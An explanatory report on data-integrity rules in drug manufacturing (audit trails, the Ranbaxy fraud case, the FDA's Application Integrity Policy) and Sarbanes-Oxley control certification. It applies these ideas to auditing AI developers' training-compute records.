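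A separate rule, 21 CFR Part 11, covers electronic records and signatures and sets the conditions under which an electronic signature is as binding as a handwritten one. The firm must securely link the signature to the record, and the FDA wants the firm to document how it identifies the signer. The FDA's 2018 guidance explains how the agency interprets these rules for data integrity, but it isn't binding, and firms may comply with the rules in other ways. At the time, the agency was still re-examining how Part 11 should apply to all the products it regulates.

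The EU's manufacturing guidelines cover documents in Chapter 4 and computers in Annex 11. The current version of the annex, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), asks firms only to consider having an audit trail, according to the consultancy ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*. The 2011 annex also does not mention separating duties or limiting each user to the access their job needs.

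The draft revision would require both, along with an audit trail that is always on. Software would have to log who made each change, when, and the old and new values, and would prompt the user for a reason. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, the revised Chapter 4 would apply to video and audio records as well as text.

Neither revision is in force yet, as far as the latest official documents show. PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4* (2025) ran from July to October. In April, Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations* that the drafters had finished reviewing comments on Chapter 4 but still had about 2,900 on Annex 11 to examine in detail. On 26 May, HPRA (2026), Ireland's medicines regulator, still listed both texts as drafts. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), from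 the EU's medicines agency (EMA), gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending final versions to the European Commission.

### An audit trail for one tablet test

High-performance liquid chromatography measures how much of a drug a tablet contains. The analyst dissolves the tablet and injects a little of the solution into liquid flowing through a packed tube. Different substances take different times to pass through, and a detector at the far end produces a peak for each. The area under the peak is proportional to the amount of the substance. If the analyst prepares a standard solution to match a full-strength tablet, then:

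drug content = 100 percent × (peak area of the sample ÷ peak area of the standard)

Suppose the standard gives a peak area of 50,000 units and the sample gives 47,300. The tablet then contains 94.6 percent of the amount on its label. If the lower limit is 95 percent, the batch fails.

The raw file holds the detector's signal for the whole run. To interpret it, a reviewer needs metadata, the information needed to understand the data. The FDA gives the example of the number 23, which is meaningless without a unit such as milligrams. For this test, the metadata include the analyst's user ID, the instrument, the time, the batch number and the settings that define where each peak begins and ends.

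Those settings can determine the result. The software measures the area between the peak and a baseline, and an analyst who lowers the baseline makes the peak larger. Adding 350 units to the area raises the result to 95.3 percent, which passes. The FDA allows reprocessing because the software sometimes draws the baseline in the wrong place. But the laboratory must follow a written procedure and keep every result, and most tests shouldn't need regular reprocessing.

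The audit trail for this invented batch might contain the following entries.

| Time | User | Event | Result | Reason entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | Analyst 14 | Runs an injection named "system check" | 94.1 percent | None |
| 09:40 | Analyst 14 | Stops an injection from batch 417 after six minutes | None | None |
| 10:20 | Analyst 14 | Completes an injection from batch 417 | 94.6 percent | Routine test |
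| 10:45 | Analyst 14 | Lowers the baseline | 94.6 changed to 95.3 percent | Baseline drift |
| 15:30 | Reviewer 22 | Rejects the result and asks for an investigation | None | Earlier injections unexplained |

A printed summary made at 10:45 would show only that batch 417 contained 95.3 percent and passed.

The first entry is suspicious, even though laboratories routinely inject a standard solution several times before a test to check their instruments. A full-strength standard should give about 100 percent, not 94.1. The analyst may have injected the real tablets under another name to find out whether they would pass, a practice the FDA has cited in warning letters to firms. The reviewer can also check the balance log to see how many samples the analyst weighed that morning.

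A fault may have interrupted the second injection, or the analyst may have seen a small peak appear and stopped the run before the software could calculate a failing result. The FDA therefore wants laboratories to save the data from aborted injections and investigate them.

Repeating a test until it gives the desired result is called testing into compliance. It works because measurements vary. Suppose the batch contains 94.5 percent, and the test's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. One test then has about a 16 percent chance of reaching the 95 percent limit. The chance that at least one of five tests reaches it is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58 percent, and with ten tests it is over 80 percent. The analyst could then file a genuine measurement from a correctly calibrated instrument, even though the batch is below the limit.

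A reviewer who has only the printout can't tell that there were other injections or that the analyst changed the baseline. With the raw file, the reviewer can restore the old baseline and recalculate the result. PIC/S would also reject a locked file that reviewers can't search or sort.

Even the full audit trail can't expose an entry that was false from the start, such as a result recorded for batch 417 when the analyst had filled the vial from a better batch.

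### Who can change the record

An analyst with administrator rights over the computer could delete a failed run, or set the clock back and repeat the test under an earlier date. The FDA recommends giving those rights to someone who isn't responsible for the content of the records. Under PIC/S's draft, no user could edit the audit trail. Only an administrator with no part in production or testing could change the trail's settings or the system clock, and the change would create an entry.

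Separating the roles of analyst and administrator makes it harder for an analyst to cheat alone, but a senior manager with authority over both could still override the separation.

The rules on failed results restrict managers more directly. A laboratory can disregard a failing result only if it documents a sound scientific reason, such as a leaking pump. The failed result stays in the batch record with a report of the investigation, and the factory's quality unit sees both before it decides whether to release the batch. A reviewer who reads several of these files may notice if the laboratory repeatedly blames the same fault for failed results.

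Laboratories that keep paper records have a similar safeguard. The FDA suggests issuing blank forms in numbered sets and counting them back in, or using bound notebooks with numbered pages. An analyst who spoils a form can start again but has to hand in the spoiled one as well, and someone has to explain any missing form.

### Does the paperwork improve the data?

Manufacturers have resisted parts of this framework for three decades, according to *The Evolution of ALCOA*. One obvious objection is that the rules produce more documents without improving the measurements.

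The European revision lends this some support. The draft annex runs to 19 pages and PIC/S's *Chapter 4* to 17. *Submission of comments on Annex 11 Computerised Systems*, from ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, says the two drafts are inconsistent and asks for ALCOA+ in the annex to be changed to ALCOA++, an even longer version of the list. A factory could add the longer list to its written procedures without changing any of its tests.

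Reviews can also become a formality. A busy laboratory generates many audit-trail entries, nearly all of them routine, and someone who must approve them all will probably stop reading them. PIC/S accepts that reviewing every entry may not be effective. It wants reviewers to focus on risky changes and check the reasons for them, and it encourages software that helps them do this.

However, the breaches that inspectors find are often more than clerical errors. A missing result or a figure covered with white-out may have shown that a batch was bad. The FDA reported in 2018 that its inspectors were finding more data-integrity violations, and that these had led to warning letters, import alerts and court-supervised settlements. The increase might mean that the rules were failing to deter violations, or that inspectors had become better at finding them.

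Paris reports that people who commented on the European drafts strongly supported modernising the guidance. Their support suggests that industry doesn't see the exercise as pointless, but it isn't evidence that modernising will improve the data.

Better evidence would have to come from independent measurements, like those in the Gujarat experiment. A regulator could retest stored samples from many factories and compare the results with those each laboratory reported. If laboratories with strict controls were no more accurate than the rest, the objection would be largely right.

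Without such a study, each rule has to be judged by what it lets a reviewer find out, so the objection is much stronger against some rules than others. Keeping an aborted injection preserves evidence that would otherwise disappear, while a second signature on the same printout adds very little.

### ALCOA for a training run

An AI developer could keep its training records to the same standard. Practice varies between companies, so the last column of this table is a rough judgement.

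| Principle | What the developer would record | Ordinary engineering practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Job identity: the person who started each job, and the model it was for | Partly: job schedulers record an account, but teams may share it |
| Legible | Units, number formats and settings, explained for an outsider | Partly: engineers keep the settings but write notes for each other |
| Contemporaneous | Time stamps from one clock source that the training team can't reset | Partly: synchronised clocks are normal, but restricting who can change them is less so |
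| Original | Raw chip telemetry: readings from the chips' own counters, before averaging | Partly: engineers collect it to find faults, but may not keep it for long |
| Accurate | The compute calculation, checked by someone outside the team | No: engineers usually check their own figures |
| Complete | Every run, including aborted ones, under consecutive numbers | No: teams often delete failed runs to save space |
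| Consistent | Dataset version: a digital fingerprint that matches the stored data | Partly: careful teams do this, but not always for every dataset |
| Enduring | Read-only copies, with all edits logged with the old value and a reason | Partly: this is normal for code but not for telemetry |
| Available | Logs that a verifier can search, with the software to read them | No: developers build these tools for their own staff |

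Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In the earlier example, 16,000 chips ran for 65 days. One reading per chip per second would give about 90 billion readings. At eight bytes each, they would take up roughly 0.7 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Recording twenty counters per chip would take about 14 terabytes.

Taking administrator rights away from the engineers who run the cluster would probably be harder. They need to fix crashes quickly, at any hour, and dividing duties as a drug laboratory does could leave thousands of expensive chips idle. A developer could instead copy each log entry, as the system creates it, to a store that those engineers can't alter.

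The record of edits would also help an auditor investigate the fine-tuning run that a developer passed off as a failed experiment. Suppose the scheduler requires engineers to state a job's purpose before it starts. If the entry said "fine-tuning for release" in March and someone changed it to "failed experiment" in May, a week before the company calculated its total for the European Commission, the auditor would know to ask about the change.

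Developers can also reprocess compute estimates until they pass. A developer that first calculates 1.08×10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation could lower its assumption to 36 percent and get 9.7×10²⁴, just under the EU threshold. The new figure might be right, and the change is well within the 30 percent error margin that the Commission allows. But if the developer had to keep both estimates and the reason for the change, an auditor could check the 36 percent assumption against the raw telemetry.

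## What happens when drug data are falsified?

Good record-keeping makes a false result easier to catch, but the regulator still has to decide how to treat the firm. The FDA had to do this with Ranbaxy Laboratories, then India's largest drugmaker. In 2005 a former manager told the agency that the company invented test results. Between then and 2013, when its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, Ranbaxy never stopped selling drugs in the United States.

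### What Ranbaxy's managers knew

A generic drugmaker has to show bioequivalence, meaning that its version delivers about the same amount of the drug into the blood as the brand-name original. Ranbaxy had hired an Indian company, Vimta Laboratories, to run clinical tests of its AIDS drugs. The first sign of trouble came in 2004, when the WHO inspected Vimta and found identical results for different patients, as Eban (2013) reports in *Dirty medicine*. People absorb drugs differently, so identical results suggest that someone copied them.

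Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked Dinesh Thakur, an engineer who managed the company's research information, to compare the company's data with its filings worldwide. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 approved products it had sold in Brazil since 2000.

Kumar took the findings to a committee of the board in late 2004. According to his slides, more than 200 products in more than 40 countries had partly fabricated data. He proposed pulling the drugs from sale, repeating the tests and telling regulators. The directors did not support him, and he resigned within two days. Ranbaxy then withdrew the seven Vimta-tested AIDS drugs from a WHO list of approved medicines. Some AIDS campaigners praised the company for dealing with a rogue contractor, while its executives kept the rest of the findings secret.

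Kathy Spreen, an executive in the American office, had become suspicious for a similar reason. Ranbaxy's figures for the amount of drug in patients' blood matched the brand-name figures perfectly for two products, though even two batches from the same factory normally vary a little. Former employees told Eban that the company sometimes tested the brand-name drug in place of its own, a swap that an audit trail would not expose.

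Eban relied on more than 1,000 internal documents and on interviews with former employees. A spokesperson for Malvinder Singh, who became chief executive in 2006, denied misconduct. Ranbaxy later admitted less in court than the former employees had described.

### Nearly eight years from report to plea

Thakur left Ranbaxy in April 2005 and contacted the FDA that August. By October the agency found him credible enough to request urgent inspections of two Indian plants, Paonta Sahib and Dewas. It gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice, as was standard for overseas inspections. In January Thakur passed on a warning from former colleagues that senior managers had moved into the plants to produce the missing documents.

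The inspectors found serious problems anyway. At Paonta Sahib, staff routinely threw away raw data. The plant's stability chambers, which hold drugs at a set temperature and humidity to test how long they last, were full of samples that weren't identified in any logbook. Inspectors had passed the same plant in December 2004. They probably found the problems in 2006 because Thakur had told them where to look.

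The FDA then took increasingly strong action. The dates come mainly from the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*, which also covers Sun Pharma, the company that later bought Ranbaxy.

| Step | What it does | Ranbaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection findings | Inspectors list the problems, and the firm can keep selling | February 2006 |
| Warning letter | The FDA demands corrections and may hold back new approvals | June 2006; two more in September 2008 |
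| Import alert | Products from the named plants can't enter the country | September 2008 |
| Application Integrity Policy | Scientific review of the affected applications stops | February 2009 |
| Consent decree | A court orders the firm to make changes | January 2012 |
| Criminal conviction | The firm pays fines and forfeits money | May 2013 |

Each of the FDA's steps left some Ranbaxy drugs on the market. The 2006 letter held up new applications from Paonta Sahib, but not those from other plants or any drug already on sale. Within nine months of Thakur's first message to the FDA, Ranbaxy had received six more approvals. The import alert barred 30 drugs, 11 of which the FDA had approved since hearing from him, but the alert did not remove pills already in American pharmacies. The FDA (2009) said it had no evidence that these drugs fell below their specifications. Yet its inspectors had taken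 samples of Sotret, an acne drug, in 2006 and found that it broke down long before its expiry date. Ranbaxy eventually admitted selling adulterated Sotret.

Most of the admissions concerned stability tests. *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (Florence, Luce et al., 2013) describes tests that Ranbaxy ran weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. The company also ran the three-, six- and nine-month tests on the same day, and kept some waiting samples in a refrigerator at 4°C instead of a stability chamber. Drugs generally break down more slowly in the cold, so a refrigerated sample may pass a test that a tablet from a warm bathroom cabinet would fail.

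Outside consultants had pointed out these faults to Ranbaxy in 2003 and 2005. In late 2006, the FDA asked to see audits by another Ranbaxy consultant, but the company said the audits were confidential. Prosecutors had to go to court for them in 2008.

The settlement came to $500 million, with $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million for civil claims. Thakur received about $48.6 million of the civil money under a whistleblower law. Both sides agreed that Ranbaxy had gained $100 million from its crimes. A firm that gains $100 million from fraud and expects to pay $500 million if caught will profit on average if its chance of being caught is below 20 percent. At the time of the plea, prosecutors had not charged any executives.

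### How doubt about one record spreads

FDA created the Application Integrity Policy in response to an earlier scandal. *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (FDA, 1991) reports that four FDA employees had taken illegal gratuities from generic drug companies, and that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications.

An FDA reviewer normally trusts the figures in an application and judges whether they show that the drug is safe and effective. Under the policy, reviewers stop that work on every affected application until the agency is satisfied that the data are reliable. Because the burden of proof moves to the firm, the FDA can withhold approval without proving that a particular application is false, and the firm loses sales while it waits.

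One false figure is not usually enough to trigger this. FDA's staff manual, *Application Integrity Policy*, calls for evidence of a "pattern or practice" that raises a significant question about the data. A pattern is more than one error or act on a matter important to the review, but a practice can be a single act. The agency doesn't have to show intent, since repeated carelessness also makes data unreliable.

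When the FDA proposed the policy, one critic objected that it would delay applications with no known connection to the fraud. The agency replied in its *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991) that checking only the applications already known to be false would be inadequate. In most cases where it had found fraud or discrepancies in one of a firm's applications, it had investigated further and found them in others. The FDA had investigated firms it already suspected, so this is weak evidence about drugmakers in general, but the policy is aimed at such firms.

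Some invented numbers show why one discovery matters so much. Suppose 5 percent of firms are dishonest and falsify half of their applications, while the other 95 percent make serious mistakes in 2 percent of theirs. The chance that a randomly chosen application is wrong is then:

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 4.4 percent

Now the regulator finds a wrong application but can't tell whether it was fraud. The chance that the firm is dishonest rises from 5 percent to 0.025 ÷ 0.044, or about 57 percent. The chance that its next application is also wrong becomes:

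0.57 × 0.5 + 0.43 × 0.02 ≈ 29 percent

A single discovery makes the firm's other applications almost seven times as doubtful as before, although nobody has opened them.

To restart the reviews, a firm has to let a qualified outside consultant search for every wrongful act, and the FDA expects to receive the consultant's reports at the same time as the firm does. This would have ruled out Ranbaxy's claim of confidentiality. The firm must also carry out a plan to fix the causes and take the people involved off FDA matters. It has to file a new application, which its most senior official certifies as true, rather than replace the bad data in the old one. FDA inspectors then visit to confirm the changes.

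Getting off the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* can take years. Its revision history shows that one medical device maker left after about 18 months and a drug company after ten years. Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant is still among the eleven firms listed, five of which have gone out of business.

The FDA rarely uses the policy, and the list records no new firm since 2011. This is more likely because the agency prefers warning letters and import alerts, which take less work to apply and lift, than because the threat of the policy works. The agency has had plenty of occasions to use it. Its warning letters to suppliers of drug ingredients tripled in 2016, largely because of data-integrity findings in China and India, according to Pink Sheet's *Top FDA Compliance Official Notes 'Revival' Of Data Integrity Fraud*.

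A firm can also avoid the policy by using a different facility. In 2009 the FDA applied it only to applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib, including those for some drugs made in the United States. Ranbaxy had planned to make a generic version of Lipitor, a widely used cholesterol drug, at an Indian plant that the FDA later blacklisted. The agency let it switch production to an American plant and approved the drug in November 2011. Sales in the first six months were $600 million, more than the whole settlement. The FDA argued that it had to judge each application by the facility involved. But Kumar's findings had concerned managers who invented data for many countries, and switching plants did not change who ran the company.

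The consent decree also required Ranbaxy to undergo outside audits, set up a separate internal office of data reliability and withdraw any application found to contain false data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*. Ranbaxy gave up its right to six months of exclusive sales for three pending drugs. The FDA later used the decree to stop two more Indian plants, Mohali in 2013 and Toansa in 2014, from supplying the United States.

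### When the false data come from a contractor

After the scandal of the 1980s, the FDA required generic drugmakers to have an independent company test bioequivalence. Each drugmaker still chose and paid its tester, as polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors, so the tester had a reason to please the drugmaker. Vimta's technical director told Eban that the company had carried out its studies for Ranbaxy as required and had not known Ranbaxy would submit them outside India.

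The FDA treats the acts of an applicant's agents as the applicant's own, so it makes little difference whether the drugmaker or someone acting for it falsified the data. Otherwise a drugmaker could hire a laboratory known for producing favorable results, avoid checking its work and blame it later.

A laboratory that falsifies data for many clients can cast doubt on far more applications than one drugmaker can. The FDA's staff manual covers a related case, in which an honest firm's application refers to data in a file that is under the policy. Staff may review the application but should not approve it until the suspect data are replaced or audited. An innocent drugmaker could therefore have to repeat a clinical study because of another company's fraud. That is harsh, but it gives drugmakers a reason to check a laboratory's raw files before relying on its summary.

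### Announced and unannounced inspections

Ranbaxy had almost three months to prepare for the 2006 inspections. American factories got no warning, and inspectors could stay for up to six weeks, while a foreign visit might last less than a week.

The FDA tested surprise inspections abroad before making them a general policy. Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) says the pilot in India and China began in 2014, paused in 2015 and restarted in 2021. NSF's *US FDA* (2025) dates the first visits after the restart to March 2022 in India and July 2023 in China. By May 2024, inspectors had made 114 pilot visits in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. On 6 May 2025, the FDA announced it would extend surprise inspections to more foreign factories.

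These counts don't show whether surprise visits find more false data. Comparing them with announced visits would be misleading if the FDA made surprise visits only to factories it already distrusted. To find out, the FDA would have to choose at random which factories got advance notice, and then compare what inspectors found.

Surprise inspections should also help by giving firms less time to tamper with records. During announced foreign inspections, the FDA has found signs that firms removed paper records and deleted electronic files, according to McGuireWoods' *FDA to Expand Unannounced Inspections of Foreign Facilities*. A manager with three months' notice can also forge missing records. Thakur's team heard that Ranbaxy staff had backdated a written procedure and left it overnight in a steam room to make the paper look old.

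Even an unannounced inspection can't recover raw data that a laboratory threw away months earlier, and an inspector who doesn't know which files to ask for may still leave with a good impression of the laboratory.

### Banned factories that still supply patients

An import alert blocks a factory's American sales, which may also cut off the supply of a medicine that few other factories make. ProPublica found that since 2013 the FDA has exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients, including antibiotics and chemotherapy drugs, from import bans on over 20 foreign factories. The agency said it did this to prevent shortages.

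The FDA and several former officials told ProPublica that they believed the exempted drugs were safe, and that manufacturers had to run extra quality checks before shipping them. But the agency did not routinely test the drugs once they were in the country. ProPublica counted more than 600 complaints in FDA files about exempted drugs from three of the factories. Sick people have bad reactions for many reasons, so a complaint doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm, but it would justify testing the drug.

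Exemptions reduce what a firm loses by breaking the rules. If a factory sells $100 million of drugs a year to the United States and 60 percent of those sales are exempt, an import ban costs it only $40 million a year in sales. The factory with the least competition gets the most protection, and it knows this before deciding whether to spend money on better controls. At one Indian plant owned by Sun Pharma, inspectors found nearly the same faults 11 years after a first alarming visit. The FDA kept the ban in place but continued to admit the exempted drugs, according to ProPublica.

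When the FDA drew up its integrity policy in 1991, two commenters warned it not to delay or withdraw an important drug made by only one company just to punish that company. The agency agreed to keep some flexibility, and its staff manual now allows reviews to continue for products that are medically necessary or have only one supplier.

Exempting an essential supplier is hard to fault in any single case, because a patient with cancer may be better off with a drug from a doubtful factory than with none. But if a regulator always grants the exemption, essential suppliers learn to expect it. The regulator could preserve more of the deterrent by testing every exempted batch at the firm's expense and setting an end date for the exemption, which would give other manufacturers time to prepare.

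### Refusing an AI developer's filings

Suppose a developer has reported five models to the European Commission as below 10²⁵ FLOP. An auditor then finds that the total for one of them, 8×10²⁴, left out 3×10²⁴ FLOP used for synthetic training data, so the true figure is 1.1×10²⁵. If the Commission copied the FDA and stopped reading the developer's filings, this would have very little effect, because an AI developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

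A refusal would need a consequence. Under a new rule, the Commission could treat all five models as above the threshold, with the duties that follow, until an outside auditor had recalculated each total from the raw logs. The auditor would send its results to the Commission and the developer at the same time. The developer would have to pay for the audit, even if its totals for the other four models turned out to be right.

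One wrong total could be an honest mistake, so the Commission would also need something like the FDA's test of a pattern or practice. A script that left out synthetic data for every model would meet that test, even if nobody meant to deceive. The Commission should then doubt every figure the script produced. If it doubted only figures from the cluster of chips behind the false total, the developer could train its next model on another cluster, much as Ranbaxy moved its generic Lipitor to another plant.

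A regulator that threatened to take a model off the market would face pressure to exempt it. Hospitals and software companies that had built products on the model would ask for more time, and the regulator would probably agree if only a few developers offered anything comparable. Some customers could switch to a rival developer faster than a patient can find another source of a scarce drug, but they would have to retest their products, and the rival might not have enough chips to serve them all.

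The regulator could avoid much of this by leaving existing models in use, with extra checks, and applying the harsher presumption to unreleased models, since nobody depends on those yet.

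## Does certifying internal controls improve reports?

Before the FDA resumes work on a suspect drugmaker's applications, the firm's most senior official has to certify that its new data are true. American law requires a similar certification from the executives of every company that files regular accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, whether or not anyone suspects the company. Congress added this rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The Act also made companies report on their internal controls, and made many of them hire an auditor to check those reports.

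### Two signatures, an assessment and an audit

Section 302 of the Act (*15 U.S.C. § 7241*) requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify in every annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed it and that, as far as they know, it contains no material untruth or misleading omission. An officer who never asked any questions could sign that honestly, so the officers must also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls, have designed those controls so that important information reaches them, and have recently evaluated the controls. These "disclosure controls" extend beyond bookkeeping to procedures such as telling head office about a lawsuit.

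Section 906 requires the same two officers to sign a second statement, which carries criminal penalties. Under *18 U.S.C. § 1350* (2021), an officer who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification is wilful, the limits are 20 years and $5 million.

Section 404 (*15 USC 7262*) deals only with controls over the accounts. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes these as controls designed to give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable. Under part (a), management must assess each year whether these controls work. Under part (b), the company's outside auditor must give its own verdict on that assessment.

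| Section | Who vouches | For what | How often | Which companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Chief executive and finance chief | The report and the disclosure controls | Every quarter | All that file regular reports |
| 906 | Chief executive and finance chief | The report, under criminal penalty | Every quarter | All that file regular accounts |
| 404(a) | Management | Controls over the accounts | Every year | Nearly all; investment funds are exempt |
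| 404(b) | Outside auditor | Management's assessment | Every year | Mostly larger ones |

### Following an invoice through the controls

Auditors carry out the 404(b) check under *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that inspects American auditors. They begin with the accounts and work down to the controls. A large company may have thousands of controls, and many could fail without changing the accounts much.

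Suppose a furniture maker buys $120 million of timber and fittings a year, and a $2 million error in its accounts would matter to investors. Purchases are clearly large enough to examine, so the auditor asks what could go wrong with them. The company might record a bill for timber that never arrived, accept the wrong price, or leave out a bill. Its main control is to have a clerk compare each invoice with the order and the delivery note before the company pays. This should catch the first two errors but not the third, because a missing invoice gives the clerk nothing to compare. To catch missing invoices, the company needs another control, such as a monthly list of deliveries without invoices.

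Next, the auditor follows one purchase from the order to the ledger, reading the documents the staff use and asking each person what they do when the documents disagree. Their answers may differ from the procedure in the company's manual.

The auditor then tests the control's design: whether the match would catch errors if everyone followed the procedure. It wouldn't if the clerk could also edit the delivery records. To test whether staff follow the procedure, the auditor might draw 40 invoices from the year and repeat the match on each. Asking the clerk isn't enough, and neither is finding the clerk's initials on an invoice, because the clerk could have initialled it without doing the match.

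The auditor grades any fault by the error it could let through.

| Finding | Purchases exposed | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk forgot to initial one invoice, which matches when the auditor checks it | Very little | Deficiency |
| The clerk can approve mismatched invoices below $10,000 alone, and all invoices of that size total $1.5 million a year | Up to $1.5 million | Significant deficiency |
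| The clerk can approve any mismatched invoice alone | Up to $120 million | Material weakness |

A material weakness is a fault, or a combination of faults, that leaves a reasonable possibility that nobody will prevent or detect a material error in the accounts in time. The last fault in the table could count as one even if all 40 sampled invoices were correct. It might count as less serious if a regular stock count would reveal missing timber before the error reached $2 million.

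If a company has even one material weakness in its controls, management cannot call them effective and the auditor must give an adverse opinion on them. The accounts may still be right, and the auditor can approve them after checking more invoices directly. Management and the auditor both judge the controls as they stand on the last day of the financial year, so a weakness that the auditor finds in March and the company fixes by December may never appear in the report.

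### Do audited controls produce better accounts?

Nearly all the useful evidence concerns 404(b). Executives of every reporting company must sign under sections 302 and 906, so researchers have no similar companies without signatures for comparison. Many companies, however, are exempt from 404(b). The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), which proposes exempting more companies, reviews what has happened at companies with and without the auditor's check.

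Companies exempt from auditor attestation report ineffective controls far more often than companies that need it. About 25 percent of exempt companies reported ineffective controls four years in a row, ending in 2024, compared with about 4 percent of mid-sized companies that needed attestation and 0.4 percent of the largest companies. Auditors may have pressed their clients to fix the faults. But exempt companies are mostly small, and a company with three accountants has trouble assigning different people to approve and record a payment, with or without an auditor. The 25 percent figure does show that disclosure alone often fails to get controls fixed.

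Restatements are a better measure of whether the accounts were right. A company restates when it reissues old accounts to correct a material error that its controls missed. The SEC found that exempt companies restate only slightly more often than the mid-sized companies that need attestation. This suggests that attestation has a small benefit at most, but the comparison may understate the benefit because the exempt group includes many companies with little or no revenue, which tend to restate less. Newly listed companies with a temporary exemption restate more often than either group, but they are also younger and may just be worse at accounting.

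There is more direct evidence that auditors change what companies admit. In 2011 the SEC's staff concluded that auditors' tests had generally led companies to disclose faults that management had not disclosed before. According to the Journal of Accountancy, companies had initially given less serious ratings to faults that ended up as significant deficiencies or material weaknesses. Managers have a reason to rate faults leniently, because companies must report material weaknesses publicly but need not report lesser faults. Management and auditors now reach almost identical conclusions at companies that need both assessments. This is poor evidence that managers would be as candid without an auditor, because each side learns what the other has found before either publishes.

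A rule change in 2020 allowed a fairer comparison. The SEC exempted smaller reporting companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue from attestation, and many of them stopped paying for it. A study compared them with companies that still had to pay and found no significant difference in the weaknesses that management disclosed or in the quality of the accounts.

This is the strongest evidence against 404(b), because a change in the rules removed the auditor's check from companies that had been subject to it. But the result for disclosed weaknesses is hard to interpret, since the effects of worse controls and less careful checks by managers could cancel out. Worse controls should eventually have led to worse accounts, and the study found no sign of this, although recently audited controls may take years to decay. The SEC likewise expects any effect on the companies it now wants to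 exempt to be gradual.

Much of the other research dates from the first years of the Act, and audits have changed since then. Even at an exempt company, an auditor who checks the accounts must now learn how the controls work and evaluate the relevant ones. The auditor must also tell management and the audit committee in writing about any significant deficiency or material weakness it identifies. An exemption therefore removes less scrutiny than it would have in 2004. Attestation probably still uncovers some faults that managers would miss or play down, but it is much less certain that it makes the accounts noticeably more accurate.

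### What the auditor's check costs

Companies disclose their total audit fees but not the part that pays for attestation, so every estimate is indirect. GAO found that among 98 companies that lost their exemption, the median audit fee rose by about $219,000 that year, but it attributed only part of the increase to attestation. A 2017 study cited by the SEC put the rise in fees at 8.8 percent, or about $100,000 a year, not counting consultants and staff time.

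Fees rise with a company's size, but more slowly than its value. A bill of $219,000 is about 0.3 percent of the value of a $75 million company and 0.01 percent of the value of a $2 billion one. Research on small companies near the cut-off has found that those required to get attestation paid much more for their audits and had lower stock returns than exempt companies of similar size.

Fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies bought the check voluntarily in 2024, which suggests that most managers think it costs more than it is worth to the company. Their choice doesn't settle whether the law should require it, because some of the benefit goes to other people, such as investors who trust the whole market more, and managers with weak controls may have private reasons to keep auditors from examining them. In a survey from 2008 and 2009, corporate insiders said the benefits of 404(b) outweighed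 the costs, especially after gaining some experience with it.

### What a signature can do

Supporters of certification expect an executive who might go to prison to ask harder questions before signing. In the simple model of deterrence used for polluters, the threat of prison raises the penalty but not the chance of detection. Prosecutors also have to prove what the executive knew. If a fraud has a 5 percent chance of being discovered, and prosecutors can then prove the chief executive's knowledge in one case out of five, the chance of a conviction is 1 percent. Even 20 years in prison may not worry someone who believes the odds are that low, particularly if honest accounts would mean losing his job this quarter.

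The signature probably affects careless executives more than dishonest ones. An honest finance chief who has never asked how the overseas branches count their sales now has a good reason to find out.

A finance chief with 30 divisions can't check them all, so companies often ask each division head to sign a similar statement. The division heads then ask their plant managers to sign. These sub-certifications can be useful because the people signing know the local books, and because investigators have a list of people to interview if a statement turns out to be false.

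But the top executives can also defend themselves by arguing that 30 managers had signed to assure them the figures were right. A plant manager who has invented sales will presumably sign too, and the finance chief can't learn anything about his plant from the other 29 divisions' signatures. An outsider could look at how often managers list exceptions or refuse to sign. If hundreds of people sign every quarter and nobody ever objects, signing is probably just a formality.

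Volkswagen's signed applications did not keep it honest, though one failure can't show how many other people a signature deterred.

### The exemptions in 2026

Small companies never had to comply with 404(b). The SEC repeatedly postponed the rule for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) recommended that the SEC consider making companies disclose whether they had obtained an attestation, since investors might not know.

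In 2012 Congress added an exemption for newly listed companies. It lasted up to five years and at first covered those with annual revenue under $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2012). Since 2020, companies with revenue under $100 million have also been exempt if their float is below $700 million.

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger change. Its *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) explains that companies would still need an auditor's attestation only if they had a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and had been reporting for at least five years. This would exempt about 1,600 companies, roughly 60 percent of those that now need an attestation. Management would still have to assess its own controls, and the executives would still have to sign.

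The SEC argues that costs like these discourage companies from going public. It estimates that the whole proposal, which also shortens many disclosures, would save companies about $1.9 billion a year. Companies in the exempt category would account for only 6.5 percent of the market's total float.

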